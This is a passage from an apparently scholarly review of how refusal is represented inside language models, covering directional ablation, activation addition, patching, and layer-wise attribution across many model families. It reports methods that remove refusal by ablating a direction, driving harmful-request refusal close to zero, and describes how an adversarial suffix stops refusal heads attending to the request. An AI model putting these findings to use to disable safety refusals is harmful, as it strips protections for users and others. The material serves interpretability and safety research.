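The wording of the prompt doesn't explain the difference between the families. Giving Llama 2's system prompt to Qwen 7B reduced compliance only from 79.2% to 75.5%. Across 12 system prompt settings, including no system prompt, Llama 2 7B's compliance averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while Qwen 7B's averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 may respond more strongly to system-level instructions in general.

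This limits the claim that the direction is necessary. The directions were extracted using chat templates with no system prompt, and without one, Llama 2 mostly stops refusing when the direction is ablated. An explicit instruction to avoid harmful content can evidently restore much of the safe behaviour in some way that the ablation doesn't block. Llama 2 may be following the system prompt as it would any other instruction, or it may use a different refusal direction when a system prompt is present. Extracting a new direction with the system prompt included would help to decide between these explanations. The compliance figures alone can't distinguish them, because a low figure may reflect harmless answers as well as refusals.

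### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but this holds only for the interventions, prompts and models they tested. "Necessary" means that the models stopped refusing most harmful requests when the direction was removed throughout the network. This doesn't extend to all refusals, because when Joad and colleagues ablated a direction extracted from safety refusals, their models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were problematic for other reasons, such as being incomplete or unsupported. "Sufficient" means that adding the vector at one layer of an otherwise intact network produced refusals, though the later layers still had to turn the vector into words.

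*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) shows why adding a direction and removing it need separate tests. Adding a language direction reliably changed which language a model wrote in, but removing it didn't completely erase the model's representation of language, so the model also kept some of that information elsewhere.

Ablation at every layer is also a strong intervention. In Llama 3 8B, it edits each token's activation 64 times, in both the request and the generated answer, so the result can't show at which layer or position the direction matters. It removes anything else that uses the direction, too. Arditi and colleagues accept that the direction's meaning is unclear. One of their examples suggests that the model keeps some knowledge of what it would normally refuse. When asked which of five requests it should reject, Llama 3 8B picked the same three with and without the direction. But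 its reasons were incoherent after ablation, and this is only one prompt.

Another problem is that ablation treats zero as the neutral value. Suppose harmless activations average 10 along the direction and harmful ones average 15. Ablation sets both to 0, which is much further from either average than they are from each other. Moving the harmful activations to 10 would remove the difference without creating an unusual state. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) develops an intervention that allows for a nonzero neutral value, and reports that methods that don't can sometimes make a model output nonsense. Arditi and colleagues' limit on changes to harmless answers should exclude the worst of these cases.

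Subtracting the difference-in-means vector doesn't set anything to zero, and it stopped refusals about as well as ablation, but it had a larger side effect because it moved harmless activations away from their normal range. In the constructed example, subtraction would move the benign-answered mean from $(0,0)$ to $(-3,-4)$, while ablation would leave it in place. In Llama 3 8B, the loss on the model's own harmless answers (which is higher when the model assigns them lower probability) rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction.

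Choosing the best of many candidates can also make a result look stronger than it is. The validation scores of the direction chosen from Llama 3 8B's 160 candidates will partly reflect luck with the 64 validation requests. The drop from 0.95 to 0.01 was measured on new requests, so it isn't a product of the search. But the search affects the claim that one direction passes both tests, because the researchers discarded any candidate that failed to induce refusal on the validation set. In their earlier post, though, they selected the direction only for its effect when ablated, and adding it still made models refuse harmless requests.

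### Comparison with random directions

Researchers repeat the intervention with random directions to check whether the change in refusal is specific to the direction they are testing. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that ablating up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B unchanged. But in the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B, ablating random directions raised the rate of harmful compliance from 22% to 45%. Ablating the difference-in-means direction raised it to 80%, so only part of that increase is specific to the direction.

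Ablating a random direction is a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so removing it barely changes the activation. A stronger control would be a direction along which activations vary as much as they do along the refusal direction, taken from two sets of prompts that differ in some way unrelated to refusal.

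Random additions can have larger effects, because the researcher chooses the length of the vector. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that adding random vectors could raise the probability of harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%. A drop in refusals after adding or subtracting a vector is therefore weak evidence about that vector unless random vectors of the same length have a smaller effect. Induced refusals of harmless requests are harder to attribute to general damage to the model. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies when models decline to answer, found no clear change in how often they declined as the strength of a random direction increased, although this control used only one generation run.

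The number of random directions a study tries also matters. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested whether ablating the refusal direction affects a model's ability to recognise that someone else wrote the start of its answer. In four models, ablating the refusal direction reduced this ability more than ablating any of ten random directions. In Qwen3 14B, ablating a random direction reduced it about as much. If the refusal direction were no different from the random ones, it would still rank first out of 11 about 9% of the time, so the size of the gap is more informative than the ranking.

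### A statistical audit of the claim

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, tested the refusal result with a method that limits the risk of certifying a false claim. Before the final test, they wrote down each claim, its candidate directions and the expected number of trials. In each trial, they drew a request at random, ran the model with the intervention and recorded whether it refused. They kept a running measure of the evidence for the claim and certified the claim once the measure reached 20. If a claim is false, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds however long the test runs, so they could stop as soon as they had enough evidence.

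The claims had the form "removing some direction stops the model refusing more than 90% of harmful requests", with similar claims at 50% and 75%, and the same three thresholds for adding a direction to produce refusals of harmless requests. The audit drew on 572 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. In the five models that refused most harmful requests, He and colleagues certified all 30 claims. At the 90% threshold, the ablation claims took 120 to 200 trials and the addition claims 120 to 886. They then ran the leading directions on the full sets of requests:

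| Model | Harmful requests refused, before | With a direction removed | Harmless requests refused, before | With a direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 64.7% | 1.4% | 7.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 90.6% | 0.2% | 6.9% | 97.9% |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 80.8% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.3% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 99.8% |

The audit extends the original finding to newer models and larger test sets, and it makes chance a very unlikely explanation. It doesn't establish that a single direction works for both ablation and addition, because He and colleagues certified the two separately, each with its own best direction, although these directions came from layers no more than two apart. The certificates also apply only to these collections of requests, not to harmful requests in general, and the researchers had already used 100 requests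 from the collections to choose the candidate directions.

The measure of refusal is also narrow. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if one of 23 phrases appeared in its first 12 tokens, and they recorded nothing else about it. A model would pass the ablation test if it produced nonsense, or if it began to comply and then refused in the second sentence.

Two further models, both from the SmolLM2 family, show why the starting refusal rate matters. The smaller one refused only 6.1% of harmful requests before ablation. The audit certified that it fails to refuse more than 90% of them after ablation, but that was already true beforehand. Addition was more informative, and He and colleagues certified that none of the candidate directions could make either SmolLM2 model refuse even half of the harmless requests.

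## The layers where the refusal signal appears and the parts that write it

Ablating a direction at every layer can stop a model from refusing, but it doesn't show at what depth the direction matters or which blocks wrote it. Studies seem to contradict one another on both questions, and much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Some place the signal in early layers and others in middle or late ones, and some attribute it to attention while others attribute it to the MLPs.

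### Three curves over depth

At each layer, researchers can measure how well the activations separate prompts the model will refuse from prompts it will answer, how much an edit there changes the model's behaviour, and how strongly the logit lens favours refusal words. These measurements may peak at different layers, because a layer can hold information that the model has not yet used, and the model can be on course to refuse well before a refusal word ranks first in the logit lens.

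Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, measured both separability and the effect of interventions in a Qwen3.5 model with 64 layers. They wrote each of 108 messages as a statement, as a question, and as a question followed by "Yes". The added "Yes" restores the meaning of the statement, but the model refused only 19.4% of these messages, compared with 29.6% of the statements. It refused 8.3% of the questions without "Yes".

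A simple classifier could tell the three forms apart at every layer, including layer 1, with at most one error in 324 prompts. The forms differ in punctuation and wording, so this result is unsurprising and is not evidence about refusal. To predict refusal, Xu and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction at each layer and measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUC first passed 0.95 at layer 31 and reached 0.996 to 0.998 at layers 50 to 55.

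Interventions became effective in even later layers. For 13 messages that the model refused only as statements, the researchers ran the question followed by "Yes" and replaced the activations at the last two prompt positions with those from the statement, a technique called activation patching. They then measured how much the patch closed the gap between the two prompts' scores for the first answer token.

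| Layer patched | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| 1 to 24 | at most 3% |
| 33 | 13% |
| 37 | 40% |
| 45 | 47% |
| 48 | 60% |
| 51 to 60 | 87% to 89% |
| 64 | 100% |

The last row is trivial because the activation after the final layer fully determines the scores. At layer 33, two layers after the refusal AUC first passes 0.95, the patch still closes only 13% of the gap.

One likely reason is that the patch covers only two positions. At layer 33, later attention blocks can still bring in information from the unpatched positions, while by layer 51 most of the relevant information has reached the end of the prompt. Xu and colleagues' separate test on seven messages that the model refused as statements but not as questions supports this explanation. They patched activations from the question into the statement at layers 51 to 54. Patching the punctuation mark alone removed the refusal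 in none of the seven cases, patching the final position alone removed it in four, and patching all 22 positions from the punctuation mark to the end removed it in all seven.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, refusal words become readable mainly in the late layers. Weng and colleagues found this by using a version of the logit lens to track how far the MLP blocks shift each model from compliance words towards refusal words on harmful requests, compared with harmless ones. Whether the model refuses may be determined in other layers.

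*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that ablating a direction for harm-related refusals at layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, had almost no effect on the model's responses to harmful requests. The effect appeared at layer 20 and persisted at layer 31. At layer 31, the ablation also changed the wording of the remaining refusals, from "I cannot provide instructions" to warnings such as "This is a dangerous request", and affected a second category of refusals that the direction was not meant to control. Both changes suggest that by layer 31 the direction is partly about how to phrase a refusal.

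### Which layers researchers select

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes the refusal direction as typically emerging in middle layers and rarely in early ones. That is a fair summary for directions chosen by their effect on behaviour, but other criteria lead to other layers:

| Model | Layers in model | Selected | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 13 | Ablation there stops the most refusals (Siu and colleagues) |
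| Phi-4-mini | 32 | 14 | Same |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 40 | 17 | Same |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 19 | Same |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 64 | 52 | Patching there changes refusals (Xu and colleagues) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | Attention 11–13, MLP 14–18 | Attention best reveals harm, then MLPs first favour refusal words (Weng and colleagues) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | Attention 18–23, MLP 28–31 | Same |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60 | Attention 36–39, MLP 50–52 | Same |
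| Qwen3 14B | 40 | Attention 38–39, MLP 39 | Same, but the MLP choice is a fallback |

Siu and colleagues' layers all lie between 42% and 53% of the network's depth, whereas the patching result is at 81%. The type of intervention probably explains some of this difference. Patching a whole activation has more effect at later layers because fewer layers remain to undo the change. Removing one direction at one layer works only if later layers still depend on that direction, so its effect can peak in the middle of the network.

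Layer numbers also don't transfer between models, even within a family. Harm is easiest to read from attention at layers 18 to 21 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, but at the last two of 40 layers in Qwen3 14B, where there are no later MLPs to choose from.

### Measuring what each block writes

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, by Weng and colleagues, is the broadest study of which blocks write the refusal signal. It compares 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, to their chat versions. The prompts are 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, each paired with a benign request of similar sentence structure.

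Weng and colleagues measured recognition of harm by training a linear probe on the output of each attention and MLP block, using 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests for training and another 30 for testing. In all 36 models, base and chat, the average AUC across layers was higher for attention outputs than for MLP outputs, with the largest gap in the early layers. They also tested whether adding a block's output to the residual stream made harmful and harmless requests easier to separate there. It did for early attention blocks, while MLP blocks had almost no effect or made the requests slightly harder to separate.

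The architecture explains part of this result. Information about the request can reach the decision position only through attention, so early attention had to contribute first. An MLP block could still have made the two kinds of request easier to separate with a linear boundary, so the architecture does not explain the near-zero gain from MLP blocks.

To measure how strongly an activation favours refusal, Weng and colleagues use a refusal evidence score. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be a set of refusal tokens such as "I", "sorry" and "cannot", and $\mathcal{C}$ a set of compliance tokens such as "Sure", "Here" and "First". For an activation $h$, with $\phi$ the model's final normalisation step and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix,

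$$z(h) = W_U\,\phi(h), \qquad \mathrm{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

This is the natural log of the ratio of the probability of refusal tokens to that of compliance tokens, as the logit lens would compute them. At zero the two sets are equally likely, and at 2.3 the refusal tokens are ten times as likely.

The refusal writing score of a block is the change in this quantity when the block adds its output. With $x^{(l)}$ the activation on entry to layer $l$ and $\tilde{x}^{(l)}$ the activation between the two blocks,

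$$\mathrm{RWS}^{A}_l = \mathrm{RES}(\tilde{x}^{(l)}) - \mathrm{RES}(x^{(l)}), \qquad \mathrm{RWS}^{M}_l = \mathrm{RES}(x^{(l+1)}) - \mathrm{RES}(\tilde{x}^{(l)})$$

where $A$ stands for attention and $M$ for MLP. A block might raise the score on every prompt, so the researchers subtract the mean on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones:

$$\Delta\mathrm{RWS}_l = \overline{\mathrm{RWS}}_{l,\,\text{harmful}} - \overline{\mathrm{RWS}}_{l,\,\text{harmless}}$$

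When we add up the contributions of all the blocks, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the gap in RES between harmful and harmless prompts after the last layer minus the gap before the first. That initial gap is zero when both prompts start from the same token. The method therefore divides a real difference in the model's output among the blocks, but how it divides the difference depends on the logit lens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attention blocks sum to −0.05 and the MLP blocks to 12.32, for a total of 12.27.

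### Stronger and later writing after post-training

The MLP total exceeds the attention total in all 18 chat models. From the base model to the chat model, the MLP total rises in all 18 pairs, while the attention total rises in only 12. The probes, by contrast, show no systematic improvement in recognition of harm after post-training.

Blocks also cancel one another less in the chat models. In the base models, the MLP blocks that push away from refusal undo 78% of what the other MLP blocks add towards it, compared with 32% in the chat models. For attention blocks, the ratio falls from 166% to 120%, so even after post-training they push away from refusal words more than towards them.

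In the base models, the final quarter of the layers supplies a median of 23.01% of the positive MLP writing, close to the 25% that an even spread would give. In the chat models, the median is 63.86%.

A weakness of this comparison is that only the chat models received inputs with their chat templates. Weng and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on six pairs, giving both models in each pair the same plain text, ending in "Assistant response:".

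| Model pair | Total MLP writing: base | Chat | Final quarter's share: base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

The total rises in all six pairs, but the final quarter's share rises in only two, so the stronger writing is a much more robust result than the shift to late layers. The shift may depend on the chat template, which this test leaves out. It could therefore occur in ordinary use without being a fixed property of the trained weights.

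### Models that reason before answering

Weng and colleagues also measured six Qwen models a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through their written reasoning, and again immediately before the first token of the visible answer. Harm remained readable from both attention and MLP blocks throughout, though less clearly in the middle of the reasoning. The MLPs wrote the refusal signal only weakly during the reasoning, but their median total jumped to 16.76 at the start of the answer. With reasoning turned off, the total at the start of the answer was 13.94 for the MLPs and −1.47 for attention.

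The model may decide to refuse before the answer starts, even though the score jumps at that point. The score reflects when the model prepares to state a refusal, which has to be where the visible answer begins. In the middle of its reasoning, a model would not normally output "I cannot" next, so a score based on those words would be low even if the model had already concluded that it should decline. That conclusion could be in the reasoning text, where attention can pick it up later.

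### Whether the vocabulary readout favours late layers

The refusal writing score can also undercount signals in middle layers, because it relies on the unembedding matrix, which is suited to activations after the last layer. A signal in a middle layer counts only to the extent that it already points towards output words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attention block at layer 12 adds 3 to a coordinate that represents refusal, and an MLP block at layer 30 uses this coordinate to raise the logit of "I" by 12. The attention block's score is 0 and the MLP block's is 12, even though the MLP block only converted a signal that the attention block had already written.

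Weng and colleagues compared the refusal and compliance tokens with 16 control vocabularies of the same size. They drew eight at random from the model's tokens and matched the other eight to the original tokens by the length of their rows in the unembedding matrix. The MLPs' positive writing towards refusal was 1.10 times the control median in the base models and 4.20 times in the chat models. For attention, the ratio rose from 0.77 to 1.63.

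These controls rule out the possibility that the MLPs of chat models simply move all logits more when a prompt is harmful. They can't show whether models turn every choice of opening words into logits late in the network, because random tokens are rarely plausible ways to start an answer. A better control would use two sets of openings that the model does choose between, such as French and English ones. If the final quarter of the layers supplied 64% of the writing for that choice too, the concentration in late layers would reflect how models choose words in general.

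The researchers also tried three other sets of refusal and compliance tokens in three chat models, which made 12 combinations with the original set. The MLP total exceeded the attention total in 11 of them. The exception was Qwen3 8B with eight refusal and eight compliance tokens taken from its own answers, where attention contributed 7.73 and the MLPs 7.16. The largest MLP contribution came from the last layer in 11 of the 12. So the result doesn't depend on one list of words. However, all the versions use the same unembedding matrix, and one would expect a peak at the last layer if the MLPs there convert an existing signal into words.

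The base models provide some evidence that the result isn't purely an artefact of the readout, since the same readout gave them an even spread over depth. But a base model that isn't about to refuse has no refusal to convert into words, so the even spread doesn't rule out an artefact.

### Patching attention and restoring the MLPs

A patching test avoids much of this problem because it measures the refusal score only after the last layer, where the score describes the model's actual output. Weng and colleagues took the attention outputs from one prompt of a harmful–benign pair, at the layers where attention best reveals harm, and inserted them into the run on the other prompt. They then repeated this while resetting a group of later MLP outputs to their values in the unpatched run. If the effect of attention reaches the output through those MLPs, resetting them should remove that effect.

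In the main experiment, resetting the MLPs in Llama 3.1 8B removed 64% of the effect of patching attention outputs from harmful prompts into benign ones. It removed 65% to 69% in Qwen3 8B and 82% to 87% in Gemma 4 12B, depending on the direction of the patch. It removed only 11% to 19% in Qwen3.5 9B, which uses a different kind of attention in many of its layers.

Resetting any set of later blocks might have some effect, so the researchers compared MLP and attention blocks at the same layers, on 50 pairs they had not used to choose the layers:

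| Model | Effect removed by resetting MLPs | By resetting attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 82.8% | 19.2% |

A negative figure means that the reset increased the effect. In these three models, later MLPs carry much more of the effect than later attention. Which MLP layers are reset matters less. In Gemma, resetting a random set of later MLPs removed 74% to 84% of the effect, nearly as much as resetting the chosen set, but in Qwen3 8B it removed 30%, less than half as much as the chosen set.

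The generated answers changed in the same way in some models. Qwen3 8B refused 11 of 100 benign requests normally, 39 after the attention patch and 14 after the MLP reset. For Gemma the numbers were 14, 58 and 16. Qwen3.5 9B's behaviour barely changed, with 29, 29 and 31 refusals. The attention patch also had little effect on the answers any model gave after reasoning, perhaps because unpatched attention blocks could still attend to the reasoning text.

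This is good evidence that the MLPs pass on the effect of attention in Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 12B. It doesn't show that the MLPs decide whether to refuse, because resetting a block's output would remove the effect whether the block computed that the request was harmful or only turned an earlier decision into words.

### Which blocks assemble the direction

Siu and colleagues look for the blocks that write the refusal direction into the residual stream. In each of four chat models, they first find the layer where ablating the direction once, at the layer's input, produces the highest rate of harmful answers as judged by Llama Guard 3. They then remove the direction only from the outputs of earlier blocks, before those outputs enter the stream. Starting with all the earlier blocks, they repeatedly drop the block that seems to matter least from the intervention, and stop when dropping another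 would lower the rate of harmful answers by more than five percentage points.

The table shows the sets that remained. The count of earlier components includes the embedding, which never survived the elimination.

| Model | Earlier components | Attention blocks kept | MLP blocks kept | Share kept | Share of full effect | Effect of the excluded components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27 | 5 | 8 | 48.1% | 88.3% | 1.6% |
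| Phi-4-mini | 29 | 2 | 9 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35 | 2 | 8 | 28.6% | 100.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 39 | 4 | 7 | 28.2% | 90.9% | 34.6% |

Between 28% and 48% of the earlier components reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect. The last column shows the complement test, in which the researchers intervene only on the components they excluded. In Gemma and Phi, this has almost no effect, which is strong evidence that the direction comes from the selected set. In Mistral and especially Qwen, the effect is noticeable, so components outside the selected set also write the signal.

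The sets are not unique either. When the researchers left any single component out of the intervention on the full starting set, the result hardly changed, which indicates a lot of redundancy. Many elimination steps involved near-ties, and breaking them at random gave somewhat different sets each time, with 8 to 12 blocks common to every run for a given model. The size of the sets also varied with the thresholds, from 20% to 56% of the earlier components.

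It is debatable whether this is a small part of the network, since it amounts to 10 of 35 components in Mistral but 13 of 27, nearly half, in Gemma. The counts also leave out every block after the chosen layer, although some of those blocks must turn the direction into an answer.

Restricting the intervention to fewer blocks reduces its side effects. In Phi-4-mini, removing the direction from all the earlier blocks lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 22.4 percentage points. Removing it only from the selected blocks, and only along the direction's largest coordinates, lowered it by 2.0 points. In that model, the direction evidently carries other information too, much of it written by blocks that aren't needed for refusal.

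Siu and colleagues also report that about half the stream's coordinates are enough for the intervention, and describe this as a second kind of sparsity. They kept the largest coordinates until these accounted for 95% of the direction's squared length, which took 51% to 54% of the coordinates. This is weak evidence of sparsity, because the same rule would keep about 55% of the coordinates in a random vector with normally distributed coordinates. In a control, they rotated the direction at random and left the activations unchanged, and the intervention stopped working. But the rotation produces a different direction, which would probably have failed even with all its coordinates.

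### Attention in one study, MLPs in the other

To see how much each block contributes, Siu and colleagues compute a difference in means on the block's own output, $r_c$, and project it onto the refusal direction $r$:

$$\alpha_c = \frac{r_c \cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

The values would sum to 1 if computed for every component, and the selected blocks account for 50% to 63% of the direction. In all four models, the largest single contributions come from attention blocks, while the MLP contributions are smaller and spread over more layers. In Qwen3 4B, the MLPs at layers 12 and 14 write against the direction. This seems to be the opposite of Weng and colleagues' result, but differences between the two studies could explain both findings.

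The two analyses cover different parts of the network. Siu and colleagues count only the blocks before the chosen layer, which is near the middle. The late MLPs that dominate Weng and colleagues' results come after that layer, so they can't appear in Siu and colleagues' sets.

The readouts also measure different things. Siu and colleagues measure how much a block writes along a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, regardless of how that direction affects the output. Weng and colleagues measure how much a component moves the logits of particular words. In the invented example above, the attention block at layer 12 would score high on projection onto a layer-13 direction, while the MLP at layer 30 would score high on the vocabulary readout.

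Taking the difference between harmful and harmless prompts also hides part of what the MLPs do. Siu and colleagues found that the MLPs in their sets generally write towards refusal on both kinds of prompt, while several attention blocks do so mainly on harmful ones. Subtraction removes the part of the MLPs' output that is the same on both, but that part may still matter when a researcher removes the direction from a block's output. This could be why 32 of the 45 blocks in the four sets are MLPs, even though attention makes the largest single contributions. "Attention dominates" is therefore too strong a summary of their own results.

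The two studies' findings are consistent if attention brings information about the request to the end of the prompt, attention and MLPs build up a refusal direction by the middle layers, and late MLPs turn it into words. Neither study tests this whole sequence. A direct test would apply both readouts to every block of the same model, such as Qwen3 4B, which is in both studies.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) treats the attention output as the place where refusal enters the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Steering with a direction estimated from attention outputs made these models resist attacks, while a direction estimated from the residual stream produced degenerate answers. But adding the same direction at either place, with the same strength, worked about equally well. The advantage therefore comes from estimating the direction on attention outputs,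 which may give a cleaner contrast, and doesn't show that refusal has to enter the stream through attention.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026) uses gradients to estimate how much each part of a model affects refusal, and finds the largest effects in the MLPs' output weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most important of these weights are in layers 1 to 6 and in the last layer, with few in between. The importance of the last layer agrees with Weng and colleagues' results, but neither of the other two studies points to the first six layers. This may be because both measure what blocks write at the end of the prompt, whereas gradients also reflect the processing of the request's own tokens, where a model would first compute what the words mean.

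### Attention heads that write towards refusal

An attention block consists of several heads, each of which draws on earlier positions with its own weights and adds its own output. Arditi and colleagues looked for the heads behind the refusal direction in their smallest model, Qwen 1.8B, by projecting each head's output at the last prompt token onto that direction. They picked the eight heads with the largest projections on harmful requests. These heads attend mostly to the request itself, as they would have to if they carry information about it to the last token.

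The researchers then studied an adversarial suffix, a string of text that gets the model to comply when appended to a harmful request. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with this suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. The last token's activation had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction both on the requests alone and with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, the similarity fell to about the level of harmless requests. The eight heads also wrote much less along the direction, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix.

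This suggests the suffix works by keeping information about the request from reaching the end of the prompt. The model may still represent the harm at the request's own tokens. But Arditi and colleagues tested only one suffix on one small model, and they didn't check whether restoring the heads' attention would restore the refusal.

The eight heads are also only the highest-ranked ones. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) ranks heads by how specifically they write the refusal direction, and finds that the top ten account for just 45% of the total in the model it analyses, while reaching 80% takes 67 heads. One head at layer 16 supplies 11.7%, and the other leading heads are at layers 11 to 16. With this kind of readout, attention has the larger share in the middle layers, but MLPs still contribute 38% of what the model writes along the direction at the decision position.

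Heads that matter for refusal can also attend to tokens outside the request. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) studied a model with its reasoning turned off, which leaves an empty reasoning section in the template before the answer. Some heads attended strongly to this section when the request was harmful, and the most influential were in the lower layers. Removing them reduced a probe's refusal score more than removing random heads did. Although the section is empty, its tokens come after the request, so attention in earlier layers may already have stored information about the request there.

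## Whether the signal persists through later layers

A refusal signal that appears at layer 12 might stay in the residual stream until the model answers, fade, or continue in another form. Researchers use four tests to find out which happens. The tests measure different things, but researchers often report the results in the same terms, such as "persists" or "decays".

| Test | What a positive result means | What a negative result means |
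|---|---|---|
| Track one fixed direction through all the layers | Other layers carry the signal along the same direction, or all activations have grown | The signal has gone, or it has moved to another direction |
| Extract a new direction at each layer | The information is still there, but later blocks may not use it | The information is no longer easy to read at that token position |
| Add the signal at one layer and look for its effect later | The vector reaches later layers, and if the answer changes, the model uses it | Later blocks cancel or ignore the vector, or it was too weak or came too late |
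| Remove the signal at one layer and look for it later | Later blocks write it again, using information that the removal left in place | Later blocks depend on the signal from that layer |

There is good evidence that information about refusal remains readable deep into the network, often along a direction that changes from layer to layer, and that adding a signal once in the middle layers can change the model's answer. There is little evidence that any one fixed direction stays as strong through the final layers, or that models restore enough of a removed signal to keep refusing.

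### Fixed directions and newly extracted ones

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, extracted one refusal direction for each model, at layer 16 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 13 in Llama 3.1 8B, and computed its cosine similarity with the last prompt token's activation at each layer. The similarity was higher for harmful prompts than for benign ones, and it rose steadily up to the extraction layer. They interpret this as the network amplifying an early refusal signal.

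Drift could produce the same rise, because the direction for a concept changes gradually with depth and an activation tends to look most like a direction extracted at its own layer. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), a study of mathematical concepts, found a cosine of 0.88 to 0.90 between a concept's vectors at adjacent layers, and this similarity decayed over about 10 or 11 layers. Vectors for control "pseudo-concepts" drifted just as fast, so the drift is a property of the residual stream, not of any particular concept. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found much faster drift. Most directions had a cosine of about 0.5 with their own version two layers away, and close to chance at eight layers.

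A direction can drift from layer to layer without losing its information. The directions for the mathematical concepts largely rotated together. Their similarities to one another stayed nearly the same at different layers, and a linear map fitted on three quarters of them predicted how the rest would change.

Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, show how much a fixed direction can miss. The Ouro models they studied pass the residual stream through the same stack of layers four times, and the user can stop after fewer loops. They computed a refusal direction after each loop from refused and answered prompts. They then measured how well a newly trained probe and the direction from the fourth loop each separated harmful from harmless prompts after one loop.

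| Model | Cosine between first-loop and fourth-loop directions | AUC of new probe | AUC of fourth-loop direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 0.41 | 0.960 | 0.880 |
| Ouro 1.4B Thinking | 0.49 | 0.967 | 0.887 |
| Ouro 2.6B Thinking | 0.84 | 0.982 | 0.966 |

New probes trained after all four loops reached 0.982 to 0.989, so nearly all the information was already there after one loop. Tracking only the fourth-loop direction would have underestimated that early information, most of all in the two models where the direction had turned furthest. Part of the gap between the probes and the direction arises because a probe is trained to separate the two groups, while a difference in means is not.

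In the same models, a probe can read the relevant information before the model reliably refuses. The probe did almost as well after one loop as after four, but Ouro 1.4B Thinking refused only 31% of harmful prompts with one loop, compared with 87% with four.

The signal can also move to other token positions. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) found that the strongest causal effect on refusal was in intermediate layers, at the tokens just after the harmful word. The signal returned at the last position, but more weakly. The model may therefore still have the signal after it declines at one position, since later attention blocks can read it from another.

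### Growth of the signal and growth of the stream

Activations usually get longer with depth because every block adds to the residual stream. If all activations double in length but keep their directions, their projections onto any fixed direction double, and so does the length of any difference-in-means vector.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, measure the relative size of the refusal vector at each layer by dividing its length by the average length of the activations there. They used three methods to train base models to refuse. In Llama 3.1 8B, when they trained on example answers or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the relative size peaked at layers 22 to 27 and then declined. Qwen3 8B had the same pattern, with a peak at layers 22 to 30. When the training examples included written reasoning about safety, the relative size instead rose gradually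 through the network. In Gemma 2 9B, training on answer pairs gave unusually large values in the late layers. Refusal evidently does not always take up a growing share of the residual stream.

This correction matters for Kompella and Mahajan (2026). *Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports a refusal signal that grows enormously towards the output. They studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model with 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18, that handles English and Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which every layer after the first has 128 small networks in place of one MLP and selects six of them for each token. They wanted to know why such a model refuses a request in English and then answers it in another language. They used 100 malicious requests, each with a closely matched benign one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

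The harmfulness direction at each layer is the difference in mean activations between malicious and benign requests, measured in the prompt. The refusal direction at each layer is the same difference between refusals and compliant answers, measured at the point in the output where the model gives its verdict.

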